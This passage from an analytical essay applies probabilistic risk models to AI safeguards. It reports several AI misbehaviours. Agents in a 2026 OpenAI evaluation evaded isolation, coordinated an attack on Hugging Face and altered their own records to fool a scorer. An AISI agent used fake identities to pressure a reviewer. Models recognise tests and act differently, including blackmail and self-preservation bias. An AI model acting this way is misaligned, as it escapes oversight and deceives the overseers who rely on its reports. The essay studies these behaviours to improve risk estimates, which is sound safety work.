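Testers can reduce the work by testing the second safeguard only on cases that got past the first. If the second safeguard is independent, it should miss 5% of them. If it misses 15% instead, about 60 such cases give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting 60 cases still takes about 6,000 trials of the first safeguard. But if that safeguard is a computer program, the trials take little effort, and the human reviewers have to check only 60 payments instead of 6,000.

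Finding no significant dependence doesn't prove that the stages are independent. If a tester sees 5 joint failures in 10,000 trials, the number expected if the stages are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 failures, so the true joint failure rate could be more than twice the product of the separate rates. A cautious analyst would use the upper end of the interval in the risk calculation instead of the product.

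Repeated runs of one task, like reworded versions of one attack, provide less evidence than an equal number of independent tests. Lia and Dipta therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. The 95% interval for the completion rate with all four hazards was 29.5% to 33.1%, well above the 21.4% expected under independence.

### A limit on tests of conditional independence

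Shah and Peters (2020), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a limit on these tests that more data can't remove. It applies when the variables are continuous, such as shaking, drift and repair cost. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in every possible situation where conditional independence holds, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular dependence, however large the sample. The test would do no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

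This is because a continuous number can hold unlimited information. Suppose the twentieth decimal place of a building's drift recorded the earthquake's magnitude. Anyone who knew the exact drift would also know the magnitude, so the magnitude would add no information about the damage, and conditional independence would hold. But in any realistic set of measurements, magnitude would still seem to predict damage among buildings with almost the same drift. No test can distinguish this case from real dependence, so a test that must never wrongly reject conditional independence also can't reject it when the dependence is real.

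The remedy is to assume that such cases don't occur, as engineers do when they assume that a tiny change in drift makes only a tiny change in the expected damage. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes the assumption explicit. The analyst predicts the hazard variable from the response, predicts the damage from the response, and multiplies the two residuals for each observation. If conditional independence holds, these products should average about zero. The false alarm rate is reliable only if both predictions are accurate enough, and they must become more accurate as the sample grows.

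This is close to the earthquake engineers' method and has similar weaknesses. An inaccurate prediction can make independent stages look dependent, as the straight line did for the steel building. The test can also miss dependence when opposite effects cancel out. Suppose large payments are more likely to get through with crafted instructions than with crude ones, but small payments are less likely to. The positive and negative products could then average zero, even though the kind of instruction matters for both sizes. The company would have to examine large and small payments separately to detect this.

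The theorem doesn't apply in the same way when the response falls into a few categories, such as "large payment to a new payee". The invoice company can compare crude and crafted instructions within each category if each contains enough payments. But the result depends on how the company draws the categories. If a category mixes obvious forgeries with convincing ones, the kind of instruction may still predict which payments get through, even though a more detailed description of the payment would remove the difference. Very narrow categories will contain too few payments to test.

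## Attackers and operators who adapt

A test of independence measures how attackers and reviewers behaved during the test. Attackers may pick another target if a company later changes its defences, and reviewers may miss more mistakes if the AI system improves and mistakes become rare. In either case, separability fails, and multiplying the old factors no longer gives the right risk.

### Why the threat depends on the defences

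The US Department of Homeland Security has used this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the formula is a poor guide to spending on defence, partly because it ignores correlations between the factors. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) makes the same objection. The argument runs as follows:

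- Attackers observe the defences, or infer them, before they act.
- They have goals, so they prefer targets where an attack is likely to succeed and would do a lot of damage.
- The threat to a target therefore depends on its vulnerability and consequence, and on those of the other targets within reach.
- A defence that lowers vulnerability or consequence also changes the threat, so an analyst who keeps the old threat will miscalculate the benefit.

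The product is still correct for any fixed set of defences, and the first premise has exceptions. A fraudster who sends the same planted instruction to a million inboxes hasn't studied anyone's defences, so a company that improves its checks will still receive almost as many planted instructions as before.

Suppose the invoice company has a second agent that pays customer refunds. A gang makes 100 attempts a year, each worth $4,000 if it succeeds. Attempts would succeed 50% of the time against the invoice agent and 40% of the time against the refund agent, so the gang attacks only invoices and the company loses $200,000 a year. For the same price, the company can either greatly improve its invoice checks or make a smaller improvement to both sets of checks.

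| Defence | Success rate, invoices | Success rate, refunds | Loss if the gang stays with invoices | Loss if the gang picks the better target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 40% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Invoices only | 10% | 40% | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Both, partly | 30% | 30% | $120,000 | $120,000 |

The fourth column shows the product calculated with the old threat. By that calculation, protecting invoices will save $160,000, but the gang moves to refunds and the company saves only $40,000. The product also ranks the two options in the wrong order, since partly protecting both agents is $40,000 a year better.

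The predicted loss can also be too high. If each attempt costs the gang $1,500 in work, attacking the refund agent is still profitable when only invoices have better checks, because an attempt brings in $1,600 on average. When both agents are partly protected, an attempt brings in only $1,200, so the gang gives up and the company loses nothing instead of the predicted $120,000. According to the National Research Council, analysts overstate the value of a defence if they ignore switching and understate it if they ignore deterrence.

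### What the attacker knows

An attacker can also learn things that the defender doesn't know. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two possible attacks, A and B. Both sides believe that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can cut that either to 100,000 for one attack or to 200,000 for both.

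The attacker wants only to succeed, so on these figures he will choose B, and the defender should protect against B. Now suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he attacks B. Otherwise he tries A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 576,000 for protecting against both.

The table gives the expected deaths based on their figures. The fourth column is for an attacker who can investigate both plans, chooses A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would.

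| Defence | No research possible | Research on B | Research on both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Mainly against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
| Against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of attack A is 0, 40% or 30%, depending on the research available, so a defender who doesn't know which case applies has no single correct number to enter as the threat. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here, that defence is protecting against both attacks. If no research turns out to be possible, this choice leads to 60,000 more deaths on average than protecting against B.

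They also wrongly claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans. They base this on the chance of an attack, which falls from 100% to 72%. But all of those attacks succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when he can investigate neither plan. In this example, better information reduces the threat but raises the vulnerability by more.

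An attacker's patience also affects both how often attacks occur and how often they succeed. Suppose the chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 90% strikes on one day in ten, on average, and succeeds 95% of the time. One who settles for at least 50% strikes on half of days and succeeds 75% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't work out the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, by studying only the target.

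Past attacks can mislead for the same reason. In another invented example, Brown and Cox divide attackers into an elite group and an ordinary group, which the defender can't tell apart.

| | Attack A: successes / attempts | Attack B: successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| What the defender sees | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

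B is easier than A for both groups, but A succeeds four times as often overall, only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. The defender sees only the totals and strengthens the defences against A. If everyone then switches to B and each group keeps its success rate on B, the overall rate rises from 29% to 49%, whereas the defender would expect it to fall to 11%.

The 91% comes from only 11 attempts, and the elite attackers may have picked the 11 easiest opportunities. If so, their success rate would fall as they made more attempts of this kind. The example still shows that a defender can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate totals for both threat and vulnerability.

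An attacker might even read the risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they look too difficult. He then chooses the third, and the attacks the experts called most likely never happen. Another attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they consider most likely to succeed, so any ranking, even a random one, would prove correct.

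### The bioterrorism assessment and the defence of expert probabilities

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced a computer-based assessment of the risk from the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. The assessment used an event tree, as reactor analysts do, and experts supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' choices at its branches. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the method and in 2008 recommended against using it until the department had corrected the method's faults.

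The committee's main criticism was that, for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary takes a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Experts can supply facts about the terrorists' resources and the available technology. The analyst should then use those facts to work out what an intelligent adversary would do after observing US preparations.

The tree also allowed for several attacks in sequence. The committee found errors in that calculation, but thought it would have failed even with correct mathematics, because the first attack would change every assumption and number in the model. Earthquake engineers have the same difficulty with a damaged building that hasn't been repaired, except that an attack also changes the hazard.

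The assessment also had faults unrelated to adaptation. Experts were asked for a range of values for each probability, but only the average of the range affected the result. Risks were reported relative to an undisclosed constant, so readers could compare two agents but not tell whether either risk was large.

The committee did not reject probability or event trees. It objected to relying exclusively on experts' estimates of what terrorists would decide.

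In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defend the older approach, arguing that every probability depends on the analyst's current knowledge, whether it concerns a pump or a terrorist. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack, and that small invented examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on a realistic scale.

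Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, but it doesn't answer Ezell's point about scale, because showing that a formula can fail doesn't show that a replacement works for thousands of targets.

Ezell is right that a probability can include adaptation. The invoice company could ask its experts how likely an attack on refunds would be if it improved only the invoice checks, then ask again for each other option. The answers would be conditional probabilities, so the chain rule would still apply. But reusing a single expert estimate of the threat for every combination of defences would leave out the adaptation. The company needs a new estimate for each combination, and each added safeguard doubles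 the number of combinations, as each added cause does in a Bayesian network.

Past data don't remove the need for judgement. Ezell cited a US military project that aimed to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of the project, which found that a simple model could come close to that target by using past values and a few facts such as population size. A model that used only past values would miss the start and end of every conflict. An analyst who extends last year's attack rate into next year would likewise miss a change in the attackers' behaviour, which a new defence may cause.

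### Calculating the attack instead of assuming it

A game-theoretic model replaces the fixed attack rate with a description of the attacker: what he wants, what he can do and what he knows. In the two-level version that Cox recommends, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the smallest loss. In symbols, the defender chooses d to minimise

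L(d, a\*(d))

where d is the defence, a\*(d) is the attack that serves the attacker best once d is in place, and L is the resulting loss. The last column of the table for the gang lists L for each option. Staying at home can be one of the attacks, so the same model covers deterrence.

The 2008 National Research Council committee proposed a version with a third level. The defender invests, the attacker observes the investments and responds, and the defender then reacts using whatever those investments made available. In a bioterrorist attack, for example, the defender could decide how much vaccine to store, predict which agent the terrorists would choose as a result, and work out how to distribute the vaccine after the release.

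These models need information that may be as hard to get as an attack rate. If the gang finds stolen refunds easier to hide than stolen invoice payments, it may already prefer refunds, and the calculated response will be wrong. In 2010, the National Research Council still considered fully game-theoretic methods undeveloped for problems of realistic complexity. It also noted that terrorists are harder to model than armies, which often write down their tactics and practise them for years. Some experts thought ordinary probabilities were reasonable if the scenario was narrow enough.

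It also suggested a simpler procedure, which is to calculate the risk, ask how attackers would respond to the result, and calculate again. The invoice company could do this without a formal model. Its first calculation favours protecting invoices. The obvious response for attackers is to target refunds, and the second calculation shows that this removes most of the benefit.

### What an attack rate measured on an AI system covers

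The measured success rate of an attack on an AI system applies only to the version tested and the effort the attackers or testers put in. Srivastava's rules for retiring old evidence address the first limit.

Attackers can cause more losses by putting in more effort, even if the system stays the same. In the completed invoice example, 10% of planted instructions are crafted to imitate a real supplier, and the company loses about 25 payments per million messages. If fraudsters notice that these instructions work and craft half of their instructions this way, the share that the agent obeys rises from 5% to 21%, and losses rise to about 123 payments per million messages. The number of attacks hasn't changed, and the agent and the checks handle each kind of instruction as well as before.

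Separate figures for crude and crafted instructions would let the company recalculate the total for any mix of the two. They won't help with a kind of attack nobody has tried yet, so a cautious company would also estimate its losses if every fraudster used the best known method.

### Reviewers who rarely see a mistake

Reviewers have no reason to defeat the checks, but their performance can still depend on the stage before them. Srivastava and Sah regard the main analytical value of their formula as showing that a company can independently reduce the failure rate and the chance that a failure causes harm. Experiments on visual search suggest that the two may not be independent when people do the checking.

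Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, the searchers missed about 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Psychologists call this tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the prevalence effect.

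Suppose reviewers of AI-generated payments behaved in the same way. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 payments as the AI system improved.

| Share of payments that are wrong | Share of wrong payments missed | Wrong payments missed | Prediction if reviewers always miss 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 | 70 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 | 7 |

The improvement from 50% to 1% is worthwhile because it cuts the number of wrong payments that get through by 91%. But multiplying by a fixed miss rate predicts a 98% cut, so more than four times as many wrong payments get through as predicted.

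The total would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the error rate shrank. That can't happen in the first row of the table, because even if reviewers stopped looking altogether, a fiftyfold reduction in errors would leave 100 wrong payments instead of 350. It could happen after a smaller improvement. If the AI system made half as many errors but reviewers relaxed and missed 20% of them instead of 7%, more wrong payments would get through than before.

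The effect also changes how a company should divide its budget between the model and oversight. Srivastava and Sah derive the rule that the last dollar spent on each should reduce the expected loss by the same amount. Their derivation assumes that the reviewers' miss rate depends only on spending on oversight. Under that assumption, cutting the model's error rate from 10% to 1% reduces losses by 90%, but on the figures in the table the reduction is 81%. A company that followed the rule would therefore overvalue improvements to the model, which is the mistake that Srivastava and Sah wanted to correct.

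Seeded-error tests can understate the miss rate. If testers make one payment in ten wrong to get results quickly, they may measure a miss rate of 16% when the rate in ordinary work, where one payment in a hundred is wrong, is 30%. A realistic test has to keep errors as rare as in ordinary work, which makes it slower.

A company could instead use seeding to keep reviewers alert. If 100 of 10,000 real payments are wrong, adding 1,000 harmless false payments raises the share of errors from 1% to 10%. On the same figures, reviewers would then miss 16 of the 100 real errors instead of 30. The company would pay for 1,000 extra reviews to catch 14 more errors, which might be worth it for large transfers but not for small ones.

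Other experiments have not always found the effect. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. The searchers had apparently noticed many of the rare targets but had already pressed the usual key. If payment reviewers make the same mistake, a short delay during which they can withdraw an approval would help more than extra training. But in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the effect persisted with harder images even when people could correct their answers.

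All of these experiments used images, and comparing an invoice with a supplier list is a different task. The invoice agent's errors are also far rarer than 1%, at 50 per million messages, so the table doesn't give a reliable miss rate for its reviewers. The experiments are still a reason to measure the reviewers' miss rate again after the AI system improves.

### How users' approval habits change

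Reviewers can also stop checking individual actions. Srivastava mentions approval steps that reviewers treat as a formality, and many AI agents let users switch such steps off. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

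Suppose that users stop half of all unsafe actions in sessions where they approve each step, and that nothing stops unsafe actions in other sessions. Then 60% of unsafe actions get through when users skip approval in 20% of sessions, and 70% when they skip it in 40%. If users skip approval more often as they gain experience, a company that tested this safeguard on new users would underestimate the damage a year later, even if the agent had not changed.

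However, the same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. This could be better or worse, depending on the action. Someone who is watching can stop a long coding task that has gone off course, but not a payment that has already left the bank.

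The figures don't show how many unsafe actions either group missed. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, or may give the agent safer work. To find out whether experience itself weakens oversight, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and insert comparable errors into their early and late sessions.

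## AI systems that adapt to the test or the safeguard

An AI system may respond to the same hazard differently in a test, under a stricter monitor, or after a trick has worked. This is an adaptive response, meaning behaviour that depends on the test, the safeguard or past outcomes as well as on the hazard. A building's response doesn't depend on whether an engineer is measuring it, even when a column fails and changes how the rest of the building moves. Attackers and reviewers also adapt, but a company can usually retest the model under their new habits. If the model itself reacts to tests, a retest may have the same fault as the first test.

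### Models that recognise a test

The invoice agent obeys 5% of planted instructions in the developer's tests. Suppose this is an average of two rates. The agent recognises half of the tests and obeys 1% of the instructions in them, and it obeys 9% in the other half. If nothing in the real inbox looks like a test, the agent will obey 9% of planted instructions there, and the company's losses will be 80% higher than the chain predicts. In symbols,

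rate in use − rate in tests = (a − a′) × (u − v)

where a is the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and a′ is the share of real cases that it wrongly takes for tests. The unsafe response rate is u when the model doesn't suspect a test and v when it does. The formula assumes that the test cases otherwise resemble real ones. A test then misleads only if the model recognises tests more often than it mistakes real work for a test, and if recognising a test changes what it does.

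Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is easiest to count when the model states it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some write there that the task looks like a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that in recent system cards, which developers publish with each major model, Anthropic and OpenAI typically use a second language model to find such statements. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that it was in a test 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models.

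Rates of test awareness are lower in other models and tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes suspected a safety test but was rarely certain. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight (freely downloadable) models it surveyed. Where awareness occurred, it depended on whether the task was plausible. It vanished, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking. A measured rate of awareness therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and task tested.

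Counting statements also misses cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model acted as if it were in a test while its reasoning contained no sign of this. Researchers can look for unstated awareness in the model's internal activity. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a simple classifier that can use this activity to separate test-like contexts from ordinary ones. But a model may carry this information without using it, so the classifier's success doesn't show that recognition affected the answer.

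To check their detection methods, some researchers deliberately train a model to behave differently when it recognises a test. One such model adds type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during tests but not in ordinary use. If the hints appear and the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, the model has recognised the test without saying so. Researchers can use these cases to compare detection methods, but not to estimate how often ordinary models behave this way, because they trained the link between recognition and behaviour into the model themselves.

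### What happens when researchers suppress recognition

The most direct way to learn whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is to change that recognition and observe the behaviour. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, did this in a study of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. They added passages about being in a test to models' reasoning, and removed such passages from it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises their result as showing that reasoning about a test made covert actions less frequent. OpenAI had trained the models against this kind of behaviour, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

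Other researchers change the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes a test that gives a model an opportunity for blackmail. When researchers removed 28 internal patterns linked to recognising tests, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail rose from none to 13 out of 180 runs, or about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 12%. If the unmodified model also ran 180 times, a tester could have claimed with 95% confidence that its blackmail rate was below 1.7%, which is less than a quarter of the rate measured after the patterns were removed.

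In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a similar experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, several of which were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, bringing its results closer to those of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

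Suppressing a model's recognition of a test can also damage its other abilities. In the research that included the blackmail test, removing a different set of internal patterns left the model able to answer simple questions but ruined its ability to reason in several steps. Some of the extra blackmail could therefore result from such damage rather than from the loss of recognition. A fair comparison would require removing an equal number of unrelated patterns and counting the blackmail again.

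There is also evidence that recognizing a test often changes a model's answers very little. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted statements about being in a test into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, removed such statements where they occurred naturally, and compared the answers on four benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* contrasts the limited effect they found with the result from Apollo Research and OpenAI. A statement inserted at the start of the reasoning had more influence than one inserted a third of the way through, which suggests that models had often settled on an answer before they mentioned a test. However, the models gave few unsafe answers to begin with, so recognizing a test could make little difference to their safety.

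The effect also differs between models. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that stated awareness of being tested made the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on one safety benchmark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes that when Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models towards or away from recognising tests, even the direction of the change varied between models.

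The formula helps explain one apparently negative result. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed awareness in two models, and neither became more biased towards its own survival. But strengthening awareness in one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, lowered its bias score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The unmodified model had used words associated with tests in only 0.8% of its answers, so there was probably little awareness to suppress. In the formula, a was close to zero although u and v were far apart. Even with strengthened awareness, only 5.2% of answers contained such words, far too few to account for the whole drop. Either the model recognised tests without mentioning them, or the intervention also changed something else.

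These results support measuring the gap for the model in question rather than applying a standard correction to every test score. A developer who can suppress the model's recognition of the test should report the unsafe response rate with and without suppression, and a cautious analyst would use the higher rate in the chain of hazard, response and damage.

### Agents that create their own hazards

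In the stage model, hazards reach the system at a rate the analyst can count in advance. A driverless car affects this rate by how it drives. An agent that pursues a goal for hours or days can affect it much more, because its earlier actions determine which computers, people and messages it encounters later. The analyst's count is reliable only if the agent keeps to the expected routes. When those routes are blocked, a persistent agent looks for others, so it is most likely to meet unforeseen hazards on the hardest tasks.

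In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software when agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and an unreleased research model drove most of the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no authorised way to access the internet or communicate, but they found ways to do both. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

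Impossible or very difficult tasks contributed to this. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An analyst who looked only at tasks that models could solve would have seen very little of the problem.

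METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly intended to discover how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had done it. OpenAI's version made no such check. Attention to the test made behaviour worse here, which is the opposite of what the blackmail experiment found, so v can be higher than u in the formula.

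AISI had a similar incident in the same month. It gave agents from seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that these agents didn't break out of their test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

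The table sets out what each evaluation relied on at each stage.

| Evaluation and stage | What the set-up relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hazard | Agents can't reach one another or the internet | They reached both |
| OpenAI, response | An agent that can't solve its task fails harmlessly | About 700 agents joined an attack on another company |
| OpenAI, safeguards | Isolation is enough without the usual monitors | Isolation failed, and OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began |
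| AISI, hazard | Agents use the internet only to fetch tools | Some approached real people and a real software project |
| AISI, response | Models with alignment training don't need explicit prohibitions | 10 of 122 runs went out of scope |
| AISI, safeguards | General security monitoring is enough | It raised the alarm only after an agent had acted |

At OpenAI, the worst error was in P(h). The designers had in effect assumed that an agent had almost no chance of encountering other agents' messages, but the agents raised that probability. The response rate also depended on the configuration. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Applying the production rate to the internal evaluation would have underestimated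 the response rate by that factor.

OpenAI also says that its reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production guardrails would have classified the activity as unsafe. These are tests on past records, run by people who knew what had happened, and METR did not check OpenAI's claims. But the tests suggest that P(d | r, h) was high largely because the safeguards were off.

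AISI's error is harder to assign to one stage. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if no permitted solution existed, so the testers accidentally created a hazard. In other runs, agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't yet tell when the agents treated the people they contacted as real and when as part of the exercise. If agents mistook real people for part of a test, a′ was above zero, and they may have been less careful as a result.

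### Runs that influence one another

Both evaluations produced many runs that were not independent. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of 533 agents that were on the message board at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to act against an outside company, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Other agents refused to take part, so the messages influenced the response but did not fully determine it.

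A test of single agents can miss this. Suppose an agent on its own has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack. If 1,200 agents work separately, the expected number of attackers is 1.2. If they share messages, and 700 agents in total take part whenever one starts an attack, the chance of an attack is 70% and the expected number of attackers is about 490. Expected losses still add, as they did for the ten subsidiaries, but each agent's probability of taking part is now about 41% instead of 0.1%.

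AISI's runs have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 10% to 36%. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and materials it had left behind. Repeating the evaluation might produce no such runs or many more. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

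An analyst may also be estimating response rates from records that the AI system can edit. METR found that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The alterations it noticed were small trials, and in their reasoning, the agents described them as a way to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR can't rule out that it missed better-disguised alterations, and it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it says were often unreliable.

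Past success can also make these responses more frequent. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. One training run that contributed to the research model saw an increase in unauthorised communication and in attempts to probe the surrounding systems. A rate measured early in that run would have underestimated the rate at the end, even for identical tasks.

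### Unsafe responses where the safeguard is weak

Suppose a system responds unsafely in 1% of cases and, in tests, its monitor misses 5% of unsafe responses. If the two failures are independent, an unsafe response gets past the monitor in 0.05% of cases. The figure rises to 1%, twenty times higher, at the Fréchet upper bound, where the monitor misses every unsafe response the system actually makes.

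An adaptive system can come close to the bound if its unsafe responses tend to be of a kind the monitor misses. For example, testers might try 20 kinds of unsafe response equally often and find that the monitor always catches 19 of them and always misses the other, so its average miss rate is 5%. If the missed kind makes up half of the system's unsafe responses in practice, the monitor misses half of them, and the joint rate is 0.5%, ten times the product.

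Training can make the monitor miss a larger share of unsafe responses, even if the system has no plan to get around it. Suppose the system gives 10,000 unsafe responses in a million cases, and the monitor catches 9,500 of them. The developer trains the system on the caught responses and eliminates 90% of them, leaving 950, but the 500 that the monitor missed remain. Unsafe responses have fallen by 86%, but the monitor now misses 34% of them instead of 5%. Multiplying the new response rate by the old miss rate gives about 73 missed responses per million, but the real number is still 500.

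A similar pattern can arise with human reviewers. Jackson and colleagues note that language models can fail in ways that hide the error in their output. A wrong answer that looks right is harder to catch, so a reviewer who does well on obvious seeded errors may do badly on the model's own errors.

The 2026 incidents include attempts to influence the safeguard directly. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in AISI's case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An analyst couldn't use a reviewer's success rate with ordinary submissions to predict how well that reviewer would handle a campaign of false identities. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

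But the Hugging Face agents adapted only to the check they expected. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, although a scorer with full access could have read that too. METR doesn't know why, but mentions that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning. This may be why OpenAI's reasoning monitors worked so well on the old records. Their success rate was measured on agents that weren't trying to mislead them, and it could fall if later models learn to do so.

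Testing the monitor on the system's real unsafe responses avoids assuming independence, as with the invoice agent's own wrong payments. A company with too few real unsafe responses can measure the monitor's miss rate for each kind of response and use the highest. In the example with 20 kinds, the highest rate is 100%, which brings the estimate back to the upper bound.

### Failures that need no adaptation

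Many failures are plain errors that would occur whether or not anyone was testing the system. In Lia and Dipta's four-hazard experiment, the biggest problem for weaker models was an app error that left it unclear whether a change had gone through. With this error, they failed 34% of the tasks they had completed without it. An agent that pays an invoice twice because it didn't check after such an error would make the same mistake in ordinary use. Stronger models failed most often by obeying someone who had no right to change the task, which made them fail 55% of the tasks they had completed without that hazard.

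These errors also persisted when the agent tried again. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93% of tasks in a single attempt with no hazards, but only 44% with all the hazards present, even counting the best of four attempts. The stage model can handle such failures if the analyst allows for the mix of hazards and for cases that are difficult for both the system and its safeguards.

The experiment doesn't rule out adaptation, since some models may have done better with four hazards than with one because they suspected a test. A company can check its own system by making the test easier or harder to recognise while keeping the hazard the same. If the unsafe response rate stays constant, the company has some grounds for using that rate in the chain.

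### Full-scale tests and random audits

An end-to-end test doesn't assume that the stages are independent, so it also counts the kinds of unsafe response that a monitor misses. But a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test of one stage may do the same in a test of the whole chain.

Engineers of highly reliable equipment face a related gap between test and use. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who once worked at an engineering research firm, describes their methods in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* The engineers specify exactly what the equipment must do and in what conditions, and build a detailed model of how it works. They compare test measurements with the model's predictions, because equipment can pass a test even if the model leaves something out. Even then, they want a realistic full-scale test before they trust the result. Byrnes's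 colleagues couldn't test their component for the Parker Solar Probe inside the sun's corona, but it worked there the first time.

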